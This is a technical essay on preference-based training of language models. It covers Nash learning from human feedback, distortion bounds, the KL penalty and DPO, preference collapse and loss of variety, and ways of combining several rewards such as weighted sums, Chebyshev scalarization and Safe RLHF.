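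$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. This is a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Because both players choose from the same policies, $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against every rival. Neither player can do better by switching away from $\pi^*$, so both playing it is a Nash equilibrium. For a single prompt with no KL penalty, $\pi^*$ is a maximal lottery. Adding the penalty makes the equilibrium unique.

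The simplest way to look for the equilibrium is self-play:

1. The policy writes two responses to the same prompt, one for each player.
2. The preference model estimates the chance that a person would prefer the first.
3. Training makes the first response more likely if that chance is above one half and less likely if it is below, with the usual KL penalty.
4. The updated policy plays both sides in the next round.

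Cycles can cause trouble here. If the policy mostly says red, green wins most comparisons, so training shifts towards green, then towards blue, and then back to red. The average of all the past policies may settle at the equilibrium while the current one keeps moving. Using that average would mean storing and running many copies of a language model, which Munos and colleagues wanted to avoid because of the memory it takes. Their method, Nash-MD, uses a single opponent that blends the current policy with the reference policy:

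$$\pi'(y)\propto\pi(y)^{1-\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives self-play, and setting $\alpha=1$ keeps the opponent fixed. The latest policy provably approaches the equilibrium, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps.

The proof covers policies stored as a table of probabilities, not neural networks. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses more realistic policies. It proves that self-play converges under certain conditions, but it also finds a possible source of instability and proposes a stabilized version.

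According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), most theoretical work models people's choices with a score because this "often leads to simpler derivations", even though it assumes that preferences are transitive, which people's may not be. Simpler derivations make theorems easier to prove, but that doesn't explain why companies chose reward models.

### How much average utility a method can lose

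Anonymous votes do not show which response has the highest average utility, so any method that learns from them may fail to choose it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss by a method's distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A method with a distortion of 2 may achieve only half of the best achievable average utility.

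Each person is assumed to give every response a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 and to prefer $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(y)-u(z)))$. The parameter $\beta$, which is unrelated to the KL weight, measures how reliably choices follow utilities. If people choose their most preferred response over their least preferred one 99% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6.

Some loss is unavoidable when each person makes one comparison. Suppose that, with $\beta=4.6$, about 19% of people give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining 81% give A a utility of 0 and every other response 0.1. The minority almost always votes for A, while the majority votes against it only 61% of the time because its preference is weak. These effects cancel, so A splits the vote evenly with every other response. The other responses also split the vote evenly with each other, since everyone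 rates them equally. A's average utility is 0.187 and every other response's is 0.081, but A can't be identified from the votes.

Gölz and colleagues proved that, with enough responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

and that Nash learning achieves exactly this. Their proof compares the Nash policy with the policy that has the highest average utility:

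1. The curve $\sigma$ is steepest at zero and flattens as the difference in utility grows. It follows that the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$ exceeds one half by at most $\beta\big(\tfrac14U(y)-\ell\,U(z)\big)$, where $U$ is average utility and $\ell=(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12)/\beta$.
2. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every rival, including the best policy. So $\tfrac14U(\text{Nash})-\ell\,U(\text{best})$ cannot be negative.
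3. The ratio $U(\text{best})/U(\text{Nash})$ is therefore at most $1/(4\ell)$, which equals $D(\beta)$.

For $\beta$ of about 4.6, the bound is about 2.34, so Nash learning achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility.

RLHF has weaker guarantees. Without a KL limit, its distortion is always above $D(\beta)$ and at most $D(\beta)^2$, or between 2.34 and 5.50 in this example. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially with $\beta$. In the population that Gölz and colleagues constructed to show this, annotators mostly compare responses A and B with a third response, C, so the scores of A and B mainly reflect how they do against C. But the reference policy almost never writes C, and the KL limit keeps the trained policy close to it, so the trained policy has to choose between A and B, whose scores are in the wrong order. If developers pick the pairs in a correlated way, the distortion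 has no upper limit.

These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires annotators to see a very different mix of responses from what the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two mixes match. They roughly match when developers sample the responses to be compared from the model they are about to train.

Distortion is also based on average utility, with each person's utility on a scale from 0 to 1, so a policy can match the best achievable average while a minority gets nothing. A designer with a more egalitarian goal would need a different measure. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient".

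Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured the ratio separately for overlapping groups of people. They used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person, and compared each group's average rating with the best average a single lottery could have given that group. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to a science question while playing people of different ages and backgrounds. The table shows the worst-served group's ratio (lower is better).

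| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chances, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Lottery adapted to each person's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

In the coffee study, Nash learning raised the average across all respondents but lowered it for several groups. The worst-served group did better with a coffee picked at random than with Nash learning. Adapting the lottery to people's groups largely solved the problem, but it requires the developer to know which groups each user belongs to. Brodkey and colleagues deliberately included groups whose tastes differed from the average, and they did not train a language model.

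### What happened when researchers trained models

Munos and colleagues trained language models to summarize online posts and had a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the summaries. Every policy in the table learned from a preference model, and the policies differed only in the opponent they trained against. The last column shows how often PaLM 2 Large chose the policy's summary over one from an ordinary RLHF model.

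| Opponent during training | $\alpha$ | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy (self-play) | 0 | 48.9% |
| Blend | 0.125 | 59.8% |
| Blend | 0.25 | 51.9% |
| Blend | 0.375 | 56.1% |
| Blend | 0.5 | 50.1% |
| Blend | 0.625 | 43.6% |
| Blend | 0.75 | 28.4% |
| Starting model | 1 | 14.8% |

The gains over RLHF came from the choice of opponent rather than from dropping the reward score alone. With a fixed opponent, the policy trained on pairwise votes lost to RLHF about six times out of seven. It still beat the starting model 94% of the time, so it probably had little left to learn from such a weak opponent. Self-play brought it level with RLHF, and a blended opponent put it ahead. The ten-point lead is based on the highest of several results that rise and fall irregularly, so part of it may be luck.

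Munos and colleagues say they did not set out to show that either approach is superior. The two approaches used different learned models, whose quality also affects the result, and the researchers did not tune each method's settings. A cleaner test would train one policy on scores and another on pairwise votes, using the same data and opponents. Because a single model judged the summaries, the win rates don't show whether Nash learning serves a divided population better. The colour experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, in which training on pairwise votes produced the majority's choice, is better evidence of that, though its voters were artificial.

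The extra computation looks modest. A preference model needs two responses for each judgement instead of the one a reward model needs, and comparing eight finished responses with one another takes 28 judgements instead of eight. But Nash-MD keeps only the current policy and the reference policy, which RLHF with a KL penalty also needs.

It is unclear whether any deployed chatbot uses Nash learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it with maximal lotteries and other alternatives to standard RLHF, and describes some of this work as "preprint-level rather than settled practice". A company could be using the idea under another name, since self-play is equivalent to online IPO, which trains a policy directly on preferences between its own responses.

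## Keeping the trained model close to its starting point

RLHF and Nash learning both use a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the model it started from. Lambert writes that most RLHF systems still used one in 2026, while many other restraints on training appeared in one model and were dropped from the next. Developers added the penalty to keep scores trustworthy and text readable, but it also affects which opinions a model expresses and how often.

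### Why developers added the penalty

Natasha Jaques and colleagues used KL penalties in 2017 for a model that composed music, and in 2019 for one that held conversations. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI followed their example in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize articles and online posts.

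Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty mainly because the reward model learns from comparisons between texts that the starting model wrote, so its scores are most reliable for similar texts. A policy that moves far from the starting model produces texts unlike those annotators have compared, and a high score for such a text may be a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still gives this reason. Ziegler and colleagues also wanted the penalty to encourage varied output. In the story tasks, annotators judged only the style, so the penalty also had to keep the story coherent and on topic. When the researchers let a small model move further from its starting point, it received higher rewards and produced less natural text.

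None of these reasons is about saving computation. Another way to deal with unreliable scores, though it takes more human labour, is to keep asking people. Ziegler and colleagues tried this by collecting judgements of the current policy's texts and retraining the reward model 19 times during training. For summaries of online posts, annotators preferred the resulting policy to one trained only on the original judgements 71% of the time. For the story tasks, the extra judgements made no difference. The researchers kept the penalty in both cases, so the experiment does not show that fresh data can replace it.

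### The best policy under the penalty

The objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, a policy $\pi$ earns

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big],$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a compact proof of which policy earns the most:

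1. Multiply each response's starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to one:
$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$
2. Take logarithms and rearrange to get $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$.
3. Put this into $J$. The terms with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, leaving $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$.
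4. The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the single best policy.

Because the reward appears in an exponent, a weak penalty magnifies small differences in score, as in the earlier example of red and blue. Halpern and colleagues add that the scores rank responses by their Borda count, so the factors by which training multiplies the responses' probabilities follow the same ranking.

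The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) defends the formula as Bayesian inference, where the starting model is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the updated belief. This principled argument for the penalty is convincing to the extent that the starting model's probabilities are a reasonable prior. They are good evidence about what fluent English looks like, but much weaker evidence about whether a chatbot should recommend tea or coffee.

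### Direct preference optimization

The best policy has a formula, but its probabilities are impractical to compute because $Z$, known as the partition function, is a sum over every possible response. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can write about $10^{45}$ different responses of just ten tokens. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe this obstacle in *Direct Preference Optimization*: "it is still expensive to estimate the partition function".

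Their method, known as DPO, never computes $Z$. Step 2 above expresses the reward through the policy, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z$, so it disappears from the difference. If an annotator preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)}\right).$$

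This is the usual reward model loss, with the policy's probabilities in place of the scores. Developers can train the policy on recorded comparisons, without using a separate reward model or having the policy generate new responses during training.

Rafailov and colleagues call RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure" and describe DPO as stable and "computationally lightweight". Here, unlike with the Bradley-Terry model, the inventors themselves give convenience as a reason for the method. They also cite its performance. In their tests, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding a conversation. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats the case for simplicity and stability. The evidence on performance is mixed. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large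 Language Models with RLHF*, cite several later studies in which DPO did worse than training with a reward model.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, the DPO shortcut leads to the same $\pi^*$ as RLHF, so it keeps whatever judgements the formula for $\pi^*$ contains. DPO also gives developers a new reason to keep assuming that every response has a single score, even though majority preferences can form cycles.

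### What happens to a 60–40 split

Suppose a user asks for a drink recommendation, and the only possible answers are coffee and tea. The starting model gives each a probability of 50%, and 60% of people prefer coffee. An accurate Bradley-Terry model scores coffee $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.405$ points above tea. The formula for $\pi^*$ implies that training multiplies the odds of coffee by $1.5^{1/\beta}$, which is 1.5 when $\beta=1$ and about 58 when $\beta=0.1$.

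The first row of the table shows the result. The other rows show what happens if the starting model mentions coffee less often.

| Coffee before training | After, $\beta=1$ | After, $\beta=0.1$ | Policy that matches people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98.3% | 60% |
| 20% | 27% | 93.5% | 60% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% | 60% |

With an even start and $\beta=1$, the trained policy matches the 60–40 split exactly. With the weaker penalty, it gives the majority's answer almost every time, even though the majority is modest. When the starting model rarely says coffee, the stronger penalty keeps that answer rare even though most people prefer it. No single $\beta$ matches people's preferences on every prompt, because the first row requires $\beta=1$ and the second requires about 0.23.

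The method therefore builds in two value judgments. It assumes that the trained model should defer to the starting model, whose habits come from web text and from whoever wrote the example answers, and that it should produce more of whatever scores highest. Readers can't tell how these are balanced from a published value of $\beta$ without knowing the scale of the scores, because doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, rescaled their scores to have a variance of one.

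Researchers disagree about whether the penalty causes the loss of variety. Without any penalty, the best policy would always say coffee, even if only 51% of people preferred it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty prevents collapse, because if the starting model gives every response some probability, then so does $\pi^*$. This is true if collapse means that a response's probability falls to zero, but a policy that said tea only 1.7% of the time would also pass that test. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty only opposes. The table supports that explanation for amplification, which shrinks as the penalty grows, but the deference does come from the penalty.

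### Lost variety in trained models

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which a trained model practically ignores minority preferences. They say this can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. To see how lopsided real starting models are, they had Llama-2-7B write two responses to each of many prompts and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. One response was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

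They suspect that length is part of the reason. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each token has a probability of one half, ten extra tokens make a response about a thousand times less likely. The measurement is also limited as evidence about opinions, because an opinion that a model can word in a thousand ways may be common in its answers even though each exact wording is rare. A 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which Xiao and colleagues cite, provides better evidence. It found that language models often put more than 99% of the probability on the dominant view, although that finding alone does not identify the training step responsible.

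In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone. A third measure, how often the summaries contradict one another, showed no real difference. But RLHF also produced better summaries, including of news articles, which were unlike the training data.

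When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, variety fell further. The formula predicts the opposite, because a strong enough penalty should return the policy to its more varied starting point. They did not explain the result, but training may have stopped well short of $\pi^*$, the best policy in principle, which a finite training run does not necessarily find.

Later work extends the finding to problems with checkable answers. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both reduced the variety of answers to mathematics problems, reinforcement learning much more so. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that this loss of variety follows from the objective itself. With a penalty weight of 0.001, which they give as an example of a weak penalty,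 scoring 0.01 points higher than another answer multiplies an answer's odds against it by about 22,000. If two solutions are equally correct and the starting model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, their ratio remains nine to one at any penalty weight.

An experiment at Meta suggests that the objective is only part of the explanation. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) first taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write solutions in five languages about equally often. They then rewarded it only for correct answers, with a KL penalty towards that even mix. The model shifted to Chinese on one set of mathematics problems, to Spanish on another, and mostly to Python when the choice was between programming languages. Under the formula, equally correct solutions should keep their starting proportions, so the mix should stay fairly even unless the model is much more accurate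 in some languages. The formula also assumes that a policy can set each response's probability separately, which a neural network can't do, since what it learns on one prompt affects the language it uses on others.

### Other penalties

The KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the policy's responses. Forward KL averages over the starting model's responses, and penalises the policy for assigning low probability to responses that model would often give. Computing either exactly would again require a sum over all responses, which *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) calls intractable, but reverse KL is more convenient to estimate because developers can use responses the policy is already generating during training. Ziegler and colleagues did not give this as their reason for using reverse KL, so whether it influenced their choice is a guess.

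Forward KL reduces amplification but doesn't remove it. Its best policy is $\pi(y)=\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\lambda-r(y))$, where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the even start and $\beta=0.1$, this gives coffee 89%, compared with 98.3% under reverse KL. Xiao and colleagues showed that a family of related divergences still passes on the starting model's bias. Within that family, only the usual KL penalty reproduces people's preferences when the start is even and $\beta=1$. GX-Chen and colleagues found that forward KL also tends to favour a single high-reward region under common settings. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that neither forward nor reverse KL prevents a model from settling on one problem-solving strategy.

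For some tasks, less variety is an advantage. Reverse KL worked better than forward KL on mathematics in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), probably because forward KL kept the model's choices more random than was useful. Another approach, described in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025), is to make the penalty stronger where the starting model is more confident. This worked better than the standard penalty for teaching a model to add numbers longer than those it had trained on.

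### Training towards a chosen mix

Xiao and colleagues looked directly for a penalty that would make the best policy reproduce the reward model's preferences. They proved that, apart from terms that don't affect the result, the penalty must be $\log\pi(y)$. Training then maximizes the average of $r(y)-\log\pi(y)$, and the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. In the drinks example, coffee gets 60% whatever probability the starting model gave it.

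When applied to real text, this produced gibberish. The smaller of their two models, OPT-1.3B, typically gave each token it wrote a probability of about one in 2,300, compared with one in seven under ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues suspect the cause is the number of possible responses. Staying close to the starting model normally keeps meaningless responses unlikely. Without that constraint, even if every meaningless ten-token string scored 20 points below a sensible answer, and was therefore about 500 million times less likely, there are so many such strings that together they would get nearly all the probability.

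Their practical version reintroduces the starting model as a filter, applying the new penalty to responses that are reasonably likely under it and the ordinary KL penalty to the rest. This reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. The method added little computation, but in the Llama-2 run behind the 29% figure, average response length rose from 108 to 254 tokens and the text became somewhat less predictable. Entropy, the paper's measure of variety, was lower than under ordinary RLHF at all nine settings tested on Llama-2-7B. The researchers did not check the method against people's actual preferences.

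GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the rewards. Their method, MARA, picks a good response that has high probability under the starting model, then gives rarer good responses just enough extra reward to make them equally probable. For the two solutions that start at 90% and 10%, the rarer one gets a bonus of $0.1\times\log 9=0.22$ at $\beta=0.1$. They report more variety with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. Training already computes the starting model's probabilities for the penalty, so the bonus should add little computation. But somebody must decide which responses count as good, and splitting probability evenly among them, such as 50% each for coffee and tea if both count as good, is also a value judgement.

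Kulkarni and colleagues let the developer specify the target mix of responses. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, a program sorts them into categories, and responses in underrepresented categories get extra reward. In the simplest version, the adjustment to each response's reward is its category's target share minus its actual share. If the target is 60% coffee and 40% tea, and 12 of 16 responses say coffee and the rest say tea, each coffee response gets $0.60-0.75=-0.15$ and each tea response gets $0.40-0.25=+0.15$.

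The table shows how often a single answer was correct when this version and three others were tested on the five-language tasks. The range covers the versions and two target mixes.

| Task | Reward for correctness only | With a target mix |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.7% | 80.2–84.0% |
| Competition mathematics | 46.7% | 38.1–45.4% |
| Programming | 37.9% | 31.7–35.2% |

All the versions came close to an even mix on these tasks. Some of the lost accuracy may come from making the model work in languages it knows less well. The method also needs categories that a program can recognize, which is easy for Spanish and Python but much harder for political viewpoints. It cannot restore a category that has vanished from the sampled responses, because there are no responses in that category to reward.

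Output can become more varied without getting worse. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version of RLHF that also rewards novelty. Its answers were more varied than those from ordinary RLHF, and GPT-4, acting as judge, scored them higher.

### Whether a model should match the split

Rafailov and colleagues give a good reason not to match people's views on every question. If half the population believes a misconception, a model should know about it but should not assert it in half its answers. Xiao and colleagues accept this limit and propose matching only on questions of opinion or taste, where no single answer is correct.

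Even there, matching can satisfy fewer people. If 60% of users prefer coffee and 40% prefer tea, a model that always recommends coffee gives 60% of them the answer they prefer. A model that recommends coffee 60% of the time and tea 40% of the time does so for only $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=52\%$. A developer who wants to please as many users as possible with a single answer should choose the majority's favourite, which is roughly what amplification does.

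The 60–40 policy does better when people see several answers. With two independent draws, 84% of coffee drinkers and 64% of tea drinkers see their favourite at least once, or 76% of everyone. A policy that always answers coffee stays at 60% however often people ask. Variety also helps with writing stories, searching for a model's weaknesses and generating training data, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning may be the better choice for the first two. For an ordinary question about drinks, a single response that mentions both coffee and tea could serve everybody without randomness, if annotators prefer such responses and the reward model learns to score them highly.

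## Adding several rewards into a weighted sum

A drink recommendation only has to suit someone's taste, but most answers have to meet several standards at once. Advice about medicines should be helpful, accurate and safe, and preferably short. Developers often create a separate reward for each quality and combine them by linear scalarization, which means taking a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,r_i(x,y).$$

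Here $r_i$ is the reward for quality $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. A weighted sum builds in the judgement that any quality may be traded for any other at a constant rate, set by the ratio of their weights. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.75 and harmlessness 0.25, one extra point of helpfulness makes up for three lost points of harmlessness, whether the response was perfectly safe to begin with or already dangerous.

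Adding rewards takes almost no computation, and a reinforcement learning algorithm can use the total like any other reward. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, attribute the method's popularity to its "simplicity and scalability". David Silver and colleagues defended single rewards on principle in 2021, arguing that one number can represent many kinds of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives, and that methods that keep objectives separate solve special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) is a direct reply to them.

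### Trade-offs that no weights select

Suppose a developer can choose between three policies and gives helpfulness a weight of $w$ and harmlessness a weight of $1-w$.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | $w$ | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | $1-w$ | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.45 |

All three policies are on the Pareto front, since switching from any one to another lowers one of the two scores. But no weights select C, because either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, which gives A or B a higher total. Maximizing either the product or the minimum of the two scores selects C.

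On a graph with helpfulness on one axis and harmlessness on the other, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximizing the sum means pushing this line outwards until it touches the last available policy. The line from A to B passes through (0.5, 0.5), and C lies just inside it, so the line being pushed outwards, whatever its slope, passes C before it reaches the last policy. More generally, a weighted sum finds only the parts of the front that bulge outwards, as Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. If the whole front curves inwards, only its two ends can maximize the sum, as Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ParetoHqD*.

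In such cases, changing the weight only switches the result between A and B. The developer gets B at $w=0.49$ and A at $w=0.51$. If C scored 0.6 on both qualities, the developer would get C at any weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Balance on average or in every conversation

A defender of weighted sums can reply that nobody needs C. If the developer tosses a coin before each conversation to choose between A and B, the average scores are (0.5, 0.5), which is better than C on both qualities. The product and the minimum of those averages, 0.25 and 0.5, are also higher than C's.

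Language models already pick their responses at random, so such a mixture requires nothing new. Mixing also fills in every dent in the Pareto front of average rewards, because the average rewards of any two policies can be combined in any proportion. Jiang and colleagues show that with a KL penalty, varying the weights reaches every point on that front. Their result, like the formula for the best policy under that penalty, describes an ideal that training only approximates.

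The right weight can be hard to find even though the weighted sum can reach every point. If A's and B's responses are equally likely before training and the penalty's weight $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy gives A's response 50% of the time at $w=0.5$, 88% at $w=0.6$ and 98% at $w=0.7$. Evenly spaced weights therefore produce unevenly spaced policies. Jiang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to summarize Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for factual accuracy. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring policies was about six times the smallest. Adjusting the weights based on the measured gaps reduced that ratio to about three, though it varied widely between test batches.

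The coin toss is worse than C when people want balance within each conversation. If users ask which medicines they can safely combine, the coin toss gives half of them a reckless answer and half a refusal, while C gives everyone a cautious partial answer. To favour C, a developer has to take the minimum or the product of the two scores for each response before averaging. The average minimum is then 0 for the coin toss and 0.45 for C. Each response still gets a single number, so ordinary reinforcement learning can maximize it with practically no extra computation. But the minimum requires the two scores to be on comparable scales, and the product again requires a zero point.

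### Arguments for a single number

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. It concerns lotteries over outcomes and has three conditions. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the group does too, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem shows that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant:

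1. If two lotteries give every person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the group is too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the list of individual expected utilities.
2. Mixing two lotteries averages each person's expected utility. Because the group also uses expected utility, the mixture averages the group's utility in the same proportion.
3. A function that always turns averages into averages is a weighted sum plus a constant.

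If the group must also prefer whatever everyone prefers, no weight has to be negative. The theorem does not determine how large the weights should be.

The same argument works with qualities in place of people. The coin toss has a higher expected score than C on both qualities, so anyone who prefers C must either reject one of the conditions or deny that the scores are utilities. Denying that they are utilities is often reasonable. For example, if the value of each quality grows with the square root of its score, C is worth 0.67 on each quality and 1.34 in total, while A, B and the coin toss are each worth 1 in total, so an equally weighted sum of these values selects C. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding utilities, but a reward model's scores may not be utilities. A Bradley-Terry score reflects how consistently people choose one response over another, which need not match how much better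 the response is.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked when a goal can be expressed as a single reward at all. The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed, holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of one numerical reward. They describe a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Five conditions are necessary and sufficient:

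- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step $t$ before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1.

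The first four, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, guarantee a utility $u$ for whole histories. The fifth allows a separate reward $r(t)$ for each step, so that

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t\cdot h$ is the history $h$ with step $t$ in front.

The fifth condition can fail when someone makes a promise. A person may prefer keeping $10 to giving it away, but prefer giving it away after promising to. The promise reverses the preference, which multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot do. A designer can avoid the problem by including a record of past promises in what the system observes at each step.

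A single reward can express some goals that a weighted sum of particular scores cannot. A preference for balance within each conversation satisfies the first four conditions, because the minimum of the two scores can serve as the utility of a response. A preference for balance on average can violate independence. For example, no single reward can express the goal of someone who thinks A and B are equally bad but prefers a coin toss between them.

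### Values that share no scale

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to completeness. Their example is a person who can either stay in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, or move to one with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option and still not find them equally good, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap. If the options were equally good, an extra $100 a year in one country would settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't.

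A weighted sum with fixed weights leaves no such gaps, because one total is always higher than, lower than or equal to another. Allowing a range of weights can leave them. Suppose any weight on helpfulness between 0.4 and 0.6 is reasonable, and one policy counts as better than another only if its total is higher at every weight in that range. Then neither A nor B is better than the other. This is still true if A's helpfulness rises to 1.05, because B still has the higher total at a weight of 0.4.

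*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that accepting the reward hypothesis means giving up on goals whose values are incomparable or share no common measure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences, and suggest rewards with several components, or utilities that are ranges instead of single numbers. They propose first evaluating each option by each value, then combining the evaluations where the context allows it, and only then deciding.

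A chatbot that finds two options truly incomparable could explain both to the user. But during training it may produce millions of responses, and some rule has to determine which ones become more likely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions are useful because they are compact, whereas a list of every comparison would be enormous and give little guidance in new situations. Incomparability is therefore a stronger argument against settling every trade-off in advance than against using numbers in training.

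### Alternatives to fixed weights

Chebyshev scalarization looks at how far each quality falls short of the best available:

1. Find the highest score $r_i^*$ that any policy achieves on each quality.
2. For a candidate policy, calculate each shortfall $r_i^*-r_i$ and multiply it by the weight $w_i$.
3. Choose the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest.

With equal weights, A and B each have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.5, and C has $0.5\times0.55=0.275$, so C wins. C also wins for any other weight on helpfulness between about 0.36 and 0.64. The method can find policies in any part of the front, including the dents. But improving a quality that isn't currently the worst doesn't reduce the largest shortfall, and the largest shortfall has kinks that make training harder, so some researchers use a smooth approximation.

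A developer can also set a limit on one quality. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this for chatbots. Annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the developers train a reward model on the first set of judgements and a cost model on the second. Training then maximizes average reward while keeping average cost below a limit $d$, using a multiplier $\lambda$ that starts at some non-negative value:

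1. Update the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
2. Measure the average cost of the policy's responses.
3. Raise $\lambda$ if the cost is above $d$, and lower it, but not below zero, if the cost is under $d$.
4. Repeat.

This method still optimizes a weighted sum at every step, but training adjusts the weight. The developer chooses a limit, which is easier to discuss than an exchange rate between rewards. The limit applies to the average across responses, which is easier to enforce than a limit on every possible response. If the developer requires an average harmlessness of at least 0.4 in the earlier example, the best mixture uses policy A for 60% of conversations and policy B for 40%. This mixture meets the requirement even though A scores zero on harmlessness.

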